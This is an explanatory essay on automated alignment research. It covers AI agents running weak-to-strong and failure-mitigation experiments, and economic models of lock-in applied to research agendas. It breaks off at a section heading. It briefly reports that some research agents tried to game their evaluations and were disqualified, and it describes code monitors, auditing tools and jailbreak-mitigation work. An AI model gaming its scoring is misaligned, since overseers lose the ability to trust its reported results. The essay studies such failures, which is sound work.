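# How early human agendas shape later automated alignment research

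## What automated alignment research is and what it could inherit

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want, and that keep doing so as they become more capable. Alignment researchers look for ways to train such systems and to tell whether the training worked. Since 2022 some of these researchers have planned to hand much of their work over to AI systems, and by 2026 AI agents were doing parts of it. The agents proposed training methods, ran the experiments and wrote up the results. People had chosen the problems the agents worked on and the scores they tried to raise, and had written most of the literature they started from. Nobody yet knows whether such early choices will continue to influence the research once agents do most of it, or whether automation will amplify the mistaken ones or correct them quickly.

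### Agendas and framings

A research agenda consists of a problem, the methods that look promising for it, and the results that count as progress. Alignment research has several agendas, based on different ideas of what the problem is.

The best-known alignment agenda trains models on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The developers of ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude have all used this method. It assumes that people can recognise good behaviour, so the problem is getting their judgement into the model. Interpretability researchers assume that outward behaviour can hide what matters, so the problem is understanding the computations inside a trained network. Researchers working on scalable oversight assume that human judgement will become inadequate, so the problem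 is enabling a weaker supervisor to correct a stronger system. OpenAI argued in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that feedback-based training relies on people's ability to supervise AI, and that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

The way someone frames a problem determines what looks relevant to solving it. For example, AI systems can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with a user's stated view even when it is wrong. A researcher who works on preference training may suspect that the raters rewarded flattery, and fix the data. An interpretability researcher may look for the place in the network where the user's opinion overrides what the model has stored about the facts. A scalable oversight researcher may ask how raters who don't know the right answer could tell flattery from a correct reply. All three could be right about the same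 model, but they would read different papers and run different experiments.

### The plan to automate the work

The plan goes back to March 29, 2022, when Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed "a minimal viable product for alignment" in his online newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He suggested that people could build an AI system just aligned enough to speed up alignment research, then use it to align more capable successors, rather than solve the whole problem themselves. Machines work faster than people and can try more things in parallel, and Leike found it much easier to judge whether an idea was promising than to come up with a good one. He asked what the best of a million machine-generated ideas might look like. He saw talent as the bottleneck, since his field had more exciting projects than people to pursue them. He also warned that a system able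 to do this work might speed up AI progress in general more than it sped up alignment.

In July 2023 OpenAI acted on the proposal by forming a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team had four years and a fifth of the computing power the company had secured to date. Later that month, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Leike divided research into two kinds of work. The first was designing and running experiments, which he expected machine learning in general to become very good at automating. The second was making decisions, from choosing a research direction to picking which script to run next, and he thought his team's job was to work out how to automate these.

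The team published its first research paper that December, as the technology news site SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023). The paper, by Collin Burns and colleagues, used a weak model to train a stronger one, as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. It also defined a score called performance gap recovered (PGR), which measures how much of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a fully supervised strong model a training method closes.

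Leike later moved to Anthropic, where his team kept the same aim. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents the task of raising PGR. The agents far outscored two human researchers who had spent a week tuning earlier methods. The experiment took its problem and its metric from the 2023 paper, and Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner co-wrote both papers. Reusing the problem and metric was sensible for a first experiment, and it is also a small, clear case of inheritance.

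### One cycle of an automated researcher

An automated researcher is an AI agent that proposes ideas, runs experiments and reports results with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes in detail how one works. Its agents were built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in teams of five, with each team assigned one alignment failure to reduce in a small open model. The failures included sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

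Before the researcher agents start, four other agents search the web for earlier work and write a shared survey that describes each method in enough detail to reproduce it. A researcher agent then reads the survey, a leaderboard of what its teammates have tried, and a briefing that names the failure and the benchmarks. It does its own web search, ranks a few candidate methods and writes a short paper on its top choice before it has any results. A monitoring model checks the code and rejects methods that break the rules, for instance by copying behaviour from a stronger model. If the code passes, the agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scores the trained model, the score is added to the leaderboard, and the agent begins again in a fresh session with a memory file of what it has already tried. The loop runs for up to 48 hours, or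 until the scores stop rising. Researchers call this hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing a method and keeping the changes that raise a score.

Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods for ten failures. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours making training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. The data brought the early version close to the released model's score on an automated behavioural audit. All of this work addressed failures that a benchmark or an automated audit can measure, and Chen and colleagues caution that it may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

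Agents had also begun to choose some of their own directions. After the April experiment, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that proposing directions was the only meaningful role people had played in it, and that the true question was when machines could do this effectively too. Results by August partly answered that question, as agents that started from an experienced researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose for themselves. The directions they chose were methods, though, and people still decided which failures to work on and what would count as fixing them. Clark also left out much of what people did in April. Wen and colleagues selected the models, built three sets of test data, removed shortcuts they had noticed in the data, and tuned the baseline methods. They concluded that the bottleneck was moving from proposing and executing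 ideas to designing evaluations.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Some research tasks are harder to evaluate than others. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses Leike's 2024 distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task has clear criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on it. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and competent judges may disagree about whether the work is good. Raising PGR on a held-out test set is a crisp alignment task, while deciding how much a good result on an honesty test reveals about a far more capable model in real use is a fuzzy one.

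Crisp and fuzzy tasks are harder to separate in practice than in definition. Searching for bad behaviour in a model looks like a crisp task, but the agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read an ambiguous transcript. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Judging whether a picture contains a bus is fuzzy but easy to supervise. It is harder to supervise judgements about what an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model implies about a different model, because the supervisor may be consistently wrong and never find out.

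Automated alignment research has begun with problems that are easy to score. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language account of the April experiment, explains that the experimenters deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat. The hope is that better weak-to-strong methods could later train agents to judge work that is harder to score. *Benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points to a side effect of starting with easily scored problems: models can hill-climb many benchmark tasks, so benchmark results tend to overstate what models can do elsewhere. Starting there also means that agents can work today on agendas whose progress can already be scored, while agendas whose progress only an expert can judge have to wait, whatever their merits.

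### What people could pass on

The existing literature probably has the widest reach, since it can influence an agent at two stages. Language models learn from text that includes alignment papers and discussions, which Leike's 2022 proposal relied on, and the agents then search the same literature while they work. In the August study, each write-up also had to cite at least five earlier works.

Humans choose starting directions more deliberately. In April the experimenters gave each agent a vague opening suggestion, such as to use interpretability tools or to think about reweighting the training data. Metrics constrain agents more than these suggestions do, because an agent can abandon a direction that scores poorly but can't change how it is scored. If the benchmarks for sycophancy miss some form of it, an agent that optimizes its scores on them has no reason to look for that form.

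Automated research can also inherit tools and equipment, whose influence is easy to overlook. Wen and colleagues gave their agents helper code and working versions of the baseline methods. They also chose two small models, partly to keep each training run under two hours. They later noted that directions involving reinforcement learning, or learning from examples in the prompt, mostly failed on models this small and might work on more capable ones. A later agent reading the record of those runs could conclude that the ideas were bad, even if they failed because the models were too small.

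Finally, people exercise judgement while the work goes on. In April, people caught agents gaming the scoring and disqualified those entries. Bowkis and colleagues expect this role to change. Early on, people set the targets and decide what the evidence shows overall. Later, agents invent new metrics and new paradigms (the shared assumptions, model problems and methods of a field), while people review the output much as a funding body reviews the results of a grant. Human preferences would then influence the research mainly through what the reviewers approve.

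### Amplification or rapid correction

People who favour automation have found both predictions plausible from the start. One commenter on the Alignment Forum, replying to Leike's post *A minimal viable product for alignment*, called AI help with alignment a major reason that their own work might not matter in the long term. They also saw "tons of ways that delegating alignment can fail", so they wanted people to do alignment research in advance.

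Both sides can accept that an agent will abandon a method that scores badly. They disagree about mistakes in the score itself or in the choice of problem, which hill-climbing on the score does not reveal.

Automated research could amplify the harm from a flawed metric, because thousands of agents using it could mislead a whole literature rather than a few papers. Bowkis and colleagues make this argument about metrics that agents will one day design, whose flaws would spread through all the research that optimises against them, but it applies equally to metrics that people hand down. The resulting papers would seem to confirm one another while sharing a single cause of error. Ten studies that each find a model safe are weak evidence if all ten rest on the same mistaken theory of how models behave. Human review may not help much, because training on human approval concentrates an agent's errors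 among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Physicists abandoned the luminiferous aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, because experiments could contradict it. In alignment, the decisive experiment may be the release of a dangerous system, which the field cannot learn from by trial and error.

The argument for rapid correction is that early human choices are first guesses that cheap labour will soon test. An agent in the August study cost about $4 an hour to run, against $150 for a human researcher, and a team of them scored roughly 150 methods on a single failure. Anthropic suggests that volume might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas will work, and might succeed in directions that people with taste would have abandoned. In April, agents did succeed in many directions that the experimenters had expected to fail. They also log their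 dead ends, which human researchers seldom publish. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) proposes first automating the research that experiments or formal methods can check, doing a huge amount of it, and using the results to help automate the rest safely. On this view, a bad metric is also exposed once methods that score well on it fail elsewhere. This happened in the April study, when one of the agents' top methods gained only half a point, which was within the noise, in Anthropic's production training of Claude Sonnet 4.

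## When early choices persist and when they wash out

Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether an early lead can keep an inferior option in use. They use the term path dependence when a later outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on the merits of the options. Lock-in occurs when an early choice persists because leaving it has become too difficult or too unlikely. The best-known examples are keyboards and video recorders, but the same reasoning applies to research agendas.

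### How a small lead can last

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how QWERTY became the standard typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes applied for a typewriter patent in 1867 and spent six years improving the machine, rearranging the keys by trial and error so that the metal typebars would clash less often. Remington took over manufacture in 1873, but at the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs had no typebars to clash, and some used a keyboard whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. The industry was nonetheless settling on QWERTY by the mid-1890s.

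David attributed QWERTY's persistence to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. It created three conditions for lock-in. The first was technical interrelatedness, because a typewriter was worth more to an office that could hire typists trained on its layout. The second was economies of scale, because each additional QWERTY typist made the machines more attractive to buy, and each additional machine made the layout more attractive to learn. The third was that the investment in training was hard to reverse. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists couldn't retrain cheaply, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. David concluded that competition had driven the industry too early into "the wrong system".

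Alignment research has rough counterparts to all three. Benchmarks, code and reviewers' expertise fit together, and each paper makes the next one easier by supplying data and baselines. People spend years learning an agenda, and the available hardware may suit some methods better than others. The comparison is weakest for retraining, because an automated researcher can take up a new method in its next session, though the people who evaluate its work can't switch as fast.

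In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, W. Brian Arthur (1983) showed how chance could decide such a contest even when everyone chooses sensibly. In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive in random order. Half the adopters prefer A and half prefer B. Each chooses whichever technology benefits them more when they arrive, and keeps it. If past adoption doesn't affect these benefits, everyone follows their own preference and the market splits evenly.

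Under increasing returns, each adoption of A raises A's payoff for later adopters. Suppose that B's natural supporters value it 10 units more than A, and each adoption adds one unit to a technology's payoff. Once A leads by more than 10 adoptions, B's supporters choose A too, and nobody adopts B again. Before that point, the lead is a random walk that rises or falls by one with each new adopter, so it is certain to eventually cross either this threshold or the corresponding one for B. Under diminishing returns, a large lead instead sends new adopters to the technology that is behind. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version of the model, concludes that the winner need not be the efficient choice and that standard taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it.

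### Three degrees of path dependence

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) disputed the facts of the keyboard case. David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which typists who switched to August Dvorak's rival layout recovered the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis examined records of typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. In 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no lasting lock-in to an inferior product in laboratory markets, according to *Battle of the Keys* (2021) on the history blog Jane Takes On History.

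The dispute over QWERTY continues. Neil Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and search experiments to examine the keyboard's origins, and his results supported David and Arthur. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, argued that David's article had firmly established two misconceptions about the case. QWERTY is therefore weak evidence that people get stuck with bad choices, although Arthur's mechanism doesn't depend on it.

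The more useful part of the reply is a classification. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguished three degrees of path dependence:

- In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone who parts their hair on the left as a child may do so for life, and lose nothing by it.
- In the second degree, the choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known that when they made it.
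- In the third degree, the choice is inferior and the error is remediable. This means that people have, or once had, a feasible way to recognise and reach a better outcome, and failed to take it.

Under this test, keeping the worse option is not an error if the expense and effort of switching would outweigh the gain.

Liebowitz and Margolis argued that third-degree lock-in should be rare, because it requires people who know enough to choose correctly but can't act on it. They used one of Arthur's own examples, in which technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10 and B gives only 4, but B's payoff rises faster. If every adopter's payoff depends on the final number of adopters, B is better once more than 30 people adopt. Adopters who look only at the next payoff will all choose A. If nobody knows how B's payoff will grow, their mistake is second-degree at most. Anyone who does know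 can buy the rights to B cheaply, subsidise the first adopters and profit later.

Sony's Betamax video recorder is a real case in which an early lead washed out. Sony launched it in April 1975 and nearly monopolised the American market for almost two years. RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format in the summer of 1977, and VHS outsold Betamax within months. The formats were almost identical technically, but VHS used a larger cassette and could record for four hours, compared with two for Betamax. Buyers wanted to record whole films and football games, and they could see that VHS would let them.

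### The degree of a flawed alignment agenda

A flawed alignment agenda could be a case of second-degree or third-degree path dependence, depending on what people know. If an agenda rests on a mistaken theory of how models behave, and no available experiment could reveal the mistake, the path dependence is second-degree. People may regret the choice later, but today they have no better alternative, so the possibility of a mistake gives them no particular reason to act. If researchers already know that a benchmark misses an important failure, and could replace it with reasonable effort, continuing to use it is a third-degree error. In that case it makes sense to act now, because researchers would gain something specific and switching may get harder as more work accumulates.

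Much of alignment lies between these cases, because people suspect that an agenda is flawed but don't know whether it is. Liebowitz and Margolis discussed a model of this situation by Robin Cowan, in which adopters try technologies of unknown merit, and each trial both improves a technology and reduces uncertainty about it. Individual adopters have little reason to try an option that looks unpromising just to benefit others, so the market can settle on the worse technology. A planner who cared about everyone's results would fund more trials. Liebowitz and Margolis classed this as third-degree path dependence, since a feasible arrangement would have done better. By the same reasoning, ignorance about an alignment agenda is remediable when an affordable test could reduce it, even if nobody can yet say whether the agenda is wrong.

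Their argument that private profit will correct such errors is less reassuring for alignment. Nobody owns scalable oversight or interpretability as a whole, so nobody stands to gain in the way that owners of land, patents or video formats do when the better option wins. But a company that runs thousands of automated researchers decides centrally what they work on, which makes it more like Cowan's planner than a crowd of separate buyers, and it could pay for the trials if it thought to.

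### An urn model of research agendas

David compared the spread of QWERTY to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw of a colour adds another ball of that colour and makes it more likely to be drawn again. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023) worked out the long-run behaviour of a large class of such models in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*. In a model of research, each colour can represent an agenda and each ball a project.

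To find where the next project goes, count the past projects n_i in each agenda i. Raise that number to the power γ, which sets the strength of increasing returns, and multiply by q_i, the agenda's visible quality. The chance that the project joins agenda i is its share of the total:

P(i) = q_i × n_i^γ / (sum of q_j × n_j^γ over all agendas j)

The new project then adds one to its agenda's count, and the probabilities are recalculated. If two agendas are equally good and one leads by 10 projects to 1, the smaller agenda attracts the next project with a probability of 24% when γ is 0.5, about 9% when γ is 1, and about 1% when γ is 2.

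**When γ is below 1**, past work helps an agenda, but each further project helps less than the one before. Early choices wash out, and the final shares don't depend on where the agendas started. In the long run, the ratio of two agendas' sizes is the ratio of their qualities raised to the power 1/(1 − γ), so the weaker agenda never disappears. With γ at 0.5, an agenda twice as good as its rival ends up four times as large, even if it began far behind.

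**When γ equals 1**, an agenda's attractiveness grows in direct proportion to the past work on it. Almost all projects eventually go to the highest-quality agenda, however far behind it started. If the agendas are exactly equal in quality, their shares of projects settle at values that depend on where they started and on early luck.

The contest can take a very long time. In *On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes*, Jiang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) measured its length by the last moment at which two competitors were tied. When the better competitor had a 20% advantage and started with a single unit, the chance of another tie fell by only about a third when the contest ran ten times longer.

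When γ is above 1, one agenda eventually receives every new project, and it may be the worse one. The outcome becomes more predictable as the starting numbers grow. When they are large, a better agenda that starts behind wins only if the ratio of its quality to the incumbent's exceeds the ratio of their starting numbers, incumbent to challenger, raised to the power γ − 1. Against a lead of 10 to 1, it must be more than about three times as good when γ is 1.5, and more than ten times as good when γ is 2. If returns grow exponentially with past work rather than as a power of it, then in the limit of large starting numbers only the starting position matters, and multiplying an agenda's quality by any fixed amount does not change the winner.

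Nobody has measured γ for alignment research, and Gottfried and Grosskinsky note that such feedback can barely be measured in real systems. Crowding and running out of easy problems would lower γ, while shared tools, citations and suitable hardware would raise it. The model is therefore more useful for working out what a belief about lock-in implies than for forecasting.

### A better agenda that starts behind

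When γ equals 1, the better agenda is sure to win, but it may win too late to matter. The following illustration uses the average path and ignores luck.

A better agenda starts with 100 projects and the incumbent with 1,000. Both grow exponentially, at rates proportional to their quality. When the better agenda has multiplied its size by G, the incumbent has multiplied its own by G^(q_worse / q_better). The better agenda started ten times smaller, so the two are level when G equals ten times the incumbent's growth. Solving for G gives:

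growth needed = 10^(q_better / (q_better − q_worse))

If the incumbent is half as good, the exponent is 2, so the better agenda must grow 100-fold and catches up when each has 10,000 projects. If the incumbent is 90% as good, the exponent is 10, so the better agenda must grow ten-billion-fold and catches up when each has a trillion projects. Automated research on a larger scale than Chen and colleagues' 1,601 methods could plausibly reach 10,000 projects per agenda quickly, but not a trillion. Faster research reduces the time each project takes, but not the number of projects the better agenda needs to catch up.

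Choosing a slightly worse approach does less harm than these numbers imply, because an established approach that is 90% as good as the alternative wastes little effort before it is replaced. The difference would matter if the missing 10% included the failures that make a system dangerous.

Random exploration helps most when the agendas are close in quality. Suppose that a tenth of new projects go to one of the two agendas by coin toss, and the rest follow the urn rule. The better agenda now has to grow about 300,000-fold instead of ten-billion-fold against the incumbent that is 90% as good, and about 80-fold instead of 100-fold against the one that is half as good. But the worse agenda permanently keeps a share of the work, about 30% in the first case and 9% in the second.

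With stronger increasing returns, the same amount of exploration may not be enough for the better agenda to overtake the incumbent. If γ is 2, the better agenda is twice as good, and a tenth of projects are chosen at random, the better agenda stalls at about 6% of projects. It overtakes the incumbent only if the random share exceeds roughly 23%. But even a 10% random share keeps some projects on the better agenda, which is one argument for deliberate exploration.

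### Hidden quality and merging agendas

The urn model assumes that the people or agents choosing projects can see which agenda is better. VHS could overtake Betamax because buyers could check the recording time for themselves. But the quality q is only how good an agenda looks to those choosing. If a benchmark has a blind spot, methods tuned to it will look better than they are, and people or agents will increasingly choose them even when γ is low and early leads wash out. Random exploration doesn't fix this, because the extra projects are scored on the same benchmark.

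The model also treats agendas as separate, with each one's attractiveness depending only on its own past work. Real agendas sometimes merge or borrow from each other, as when Wen and colleagues pointed agents working on scalable oversight towards interpretability tools. Where borrowing is easy, a head start matters less, because work on a newer agenda can use some of the older one's tools and results.

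## What automated researchers did with and without human directions

Two experiments at Anthropic tested how much a starting point from a human changes what agents do. In April 2026, the experimenters gave each agent on one team a different starting direction and gave all the agents on another team the same prompt. The different directions helped a great deal. In August, they gave some teams a research idea from an experienced human, which made no measurable difference.

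### Nine agents on one problem

The April task was to train a strong model to tell which of two chat replies people would prefer, using only a weaker model's labels. Wen and colleagues paired a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters with a student of 4 billion, and scored each training method by its PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is a score on held-out test data, and the ceiling is the student's score when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

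The two human researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods, the best of which reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each had its own sandbox, but they shared their code and posted findings to a forum.

The gap between the agents' 0.97 and the humans' 0.23 overstates the difference in skill. The humans spent two person-weeks on existing methods, while the agents had 800 hours and could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly choosing methods by their test scores, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. In both the April and August studies, some agents tried to game their evaluations, and the experimenters excluded the attempts they caught.

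Several quite different ideas scored well. One method searched the student's internal representations for a signal that separated true answers from false ones, and gave more weight to examples where this signal agreed with the teacher. It reached a PGR of 0.93. Another estimated how likely each label was to be wrong, trained the student on corrected probabilities, and reached 0.78. A third kept the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the way the student already grouped similar texts. It reached 0.75, and Wen and colleagues described it as alien. Even a simple schedule that trained on the teacher's most confident labels first and then on all of them reached 0.68.

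Results on other data were mixed. According to Anthropic, the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. That method relied on the student's guesses before training, and these were much weaker for code.

The method that failed to transfer to Claude Sonnet 4 was the one that estimated label errors, which had scored 0.78, according to Wen and colleagues. Its half-point gain there is therefore little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method's effect had vanished in production, and Anthropic also called the tested method the most effective. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied it badly. It needs a measure of how strongly the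 untrained model prefers one reply to another, but they only asked the model for a single letter, A or B, and the resulting preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They didn't try letting the model reason first, which might have produced a stronger signal. They also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit the particular data and models the agents worked with.

### Distinct directions against a shared prompt

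Wen and colleagues compared a directed team of nine agents, each starting with a different vague suggestion, with an undirected team of nine that had no distinct directions. The directed team improved faster and finished higher. Anthropic puts the undirected team at almost three times the human baseline, or a little under 0.69. The undirected team therefore achieved more than half of the directed team's gain over the human baseline.

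To measure idea diversity, the researchers had Claude sort each proposal into one of eleven families. These included self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions), data filtering, new loss functions, methods that use a model's internals, and a category for everything else. At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use:

H = −Σ p_i × log₂(p_i)

Here p_i is the share of active agents whose current idea belongs to family i. The entropy is 0 bits if all nine agents work in one family, about 3.2 bits if each works in a different family, and about 1.4 bits if six work on self-training and the other three each work in a family of their own.

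The undirected agents soon concentrated on a few families, especially self-training. Wen and colleagues call this narrowing entropy collapse. The directed agents remained spread out. The experiment's design explains some of this difference, because an agent told to use interpretability tools will naturally start with a method that uses a model's internals. The directed agents' later choices are more informative, because they did not all move to the same family even though they could read one another's findings and copy one another's code.

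This comparison has only one team per condition. The confidence intervals for entropy come from resampling individual agents, but agents on a shared forum influence each other, so the intervals don't measure how much a second directed team would have differed from the first.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of human judgement from the effect of having diverse directions. A suggestion to think about reweighting the data reflects very little expertise, and a language model could probably have written the whole list. Random or machine-written directions might have worked just as well. The April result is therefore better evidence for starting agents in different places than for having humans choose them.

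### Workflows and ready-made ideas

During development, Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse when given a fixed workflow than when given none. In the workflow, agents proposed ideas, planned, wrote code, ran a quick test and then ran full training. This led them to run a full experiment even when an idea depended on an untested assumption. Agents without a workflow first ran a small test of the assumption, and ran full training only if it held.

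The researchers also had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance. Agents that worked from this pool scored much worse than agents that started with a vague direction and developed their own ideas. The pool was heavily concentrated in a few directions, such as self-training, and extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced this concentration but didn't eliminate it. Many of the ideas also sounded principled but didn't work, and agents that had committed to them kept using computing power on them after poor early results.

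A third trial concerned how agents decide to give up on a direction. Evolutionary search keeps and modifies the ideas with the best scores, and it can maintain diversity by favouring directions that few agents have explored. But it uses only the final score, so it may drop a whole direction when training fails because of a badly chosen setting. A language model can read the training logs, fix the setting and try again. Maintaining diversity therefore doesn't by itself prevent agents from abandoning a good direction too early because of a low score.

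Wen and colleagues did not validate these development results at full scale. They describe them as consistent patterns across many runs.

### Ten failures and thirty human ideas

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested human guidance more directly in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The first version's title had "Reliably" instead of "Well-characterized". The new title describes the study's scope more accurately, since public benchmarks already measured all ten failures.

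Each team of agents, now running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to raise its target model's scores on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, a method was measured by the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when progress is uneven. For example, a method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another scores 40%, while the arithmetic mean would be 50%. If a method makes no progress on one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero.

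For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better on almost every test with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model holds simulated conversations with the target model and another grades the target's worst behaviour.

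The experimenters disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, but the check used so few test questions that it usually detected only drops larger than 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues report that instruction-following fell for the winning method on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them.

The human ideas came from 28 researchers. Each had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to describe a training method and together submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures.

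Chen and colleagues first used these ideas as a baseline. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, every human idea either scored zero or failed the capability check. On deception, according to Anthropic, methods from six human researchers closed an average of 20% of the gap, while the best methods from several agent runs averaged 85%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results and the agents' figure averages the best of about 150 noisy scores from each run.

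In 30 runs, every agent on a team started with the full description of one human researcher's method. The agents were told to implement it faithfully, then improve it. They were to switch to a different mechanism only if they had given the original idea a fair try and the alternative clearly did better. The prompt described the idea as "your anchor and where the search keeps returning". In 30 other runs on the same failures and models, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores.

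In those runs, every agent on a team got the same idea, so Chen and colleagues also tested whether giving the agents different ideas would help. They ran 21 teams on jailbreaks. Seven teams got no human idea, seven got one shared idea, and in the other seven each of the five agents got a different idea. Neither kind of guidance raised scores. The unguided teams had the highest average score, though the differences were within the margin of error.

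They measured how varied each team's methods were across eight families of anti-jailbreak methods, using the eleven methods around each point in the run. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one. This advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the value when ten of the eleven methods belong to the same family.

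These early choices appear to have had no lasting effect, but the entropy figures alone can't confirm this because they measure how concentrated each team became, not which family it settled on. The starting ideas mattered a great deal if each team ended up in a family close to its own, but not if teams with different starting ideas all ended up in the same family. The scores and entropy would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing the final families across teams.

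### Convergence on published methods

Agents working on the same failure mostly used the same kind of method, but that method differed between failures. On sycophancy, 98% of proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on an intervention that human researchers had published in 2023. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. On jailbreaks, agents combined safety training with editing the internal direction that controls whether the model refuses. Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant literature on each failure.

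The agents may also have converged on the published method because it worked best, and there is some evidence of this for sycophancy. In separate runs, Chen and colleagues restricted which training methods the agents could use. With ordinary supervised training, which teaches the model to imitate example answers, the agents closed 4.5% of the gap when they could create their own data and 6% when they had to use public data. When they could also use self-distillation, which trains a model to match the answers it gives in a better context, they closed 18.7%. With no restrictions, they closed 26.4%. Self-distillation was therefore probably a sound choice, although each figure comes from one run and the runs don't rule out a better unpublished method.

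Methods within each family also varied, despite the high percentages. In the unrestricted sycophancy run, 74% of methods used activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal representations as it generates text. The agents used it to steer the model away from sycophantic answers, then trained the model on the resulting answers. They inherited the general approach but put a good deal of work into improving it.

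Agents did change approach in response to scores. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, they began mostly with supervised training and switched to preference optimisation around the middle of the run, once it performed better. Supporters of automation predict this kind of rapid correction, but both methods were already well established, and a benchmark had shown which was better.

It is unclear whether convergence lowered the agents' scores. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how broadly agents explored and how well they scored. But scores reached about 80% of their final value in the first quarter of a run, and on most failures the agents settled on a single mechanism only later. Chen and colleagues conclude that the exploratory phase was the productive one. However, early improvements may just be easier to find, which would produce the same pattern even if exploring broadly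 had no effect.

One experiment forced the agents away from familiar methods. In new runs on sycophancy and power seeking, Claude Sonnet 5 searched the literature and rejected any proposal it did not find surprising enough. Other AI models scored the methods' novelty out of 100. With the filter, the winning method's score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The human ideas had scored 36 and 41, so without the filter the agents' winning methods were rated about as novel as the humans' ideas.

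On the benchmarks, the novel methods scored higher than the conventional ones on sycophancy and about the same on power seeking. In the Petri audits, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the conventional one, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse than the conventional one and only slightly better than no training. The agents' usual methods therefore lacked something useful for power seeking, while departing from the literature on sycophancy produced a method that mainly improved benchmark scores.

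Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the agents' working environment in the sycophancy task, to see which ones mattered:

| What the agents had | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23.3% |
| No shared forum or leaderboard | 17.1% |
| No internet and no literature survey | 20.7% |
| A literature survey but no internet | 29.4% |

The forum appears to add about six points to the score and the survey nearly nine. But removing internet access also appears to have raised the score by six points, which is as large as the forum's apparent benefit and probably due to chance. Each condition had only one run, and Chen and colleagues saw larger differences than these when they repeated a condition. The results are consistent with the survey being important but don't establish that it is.

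### Why directions helped in April but not in August

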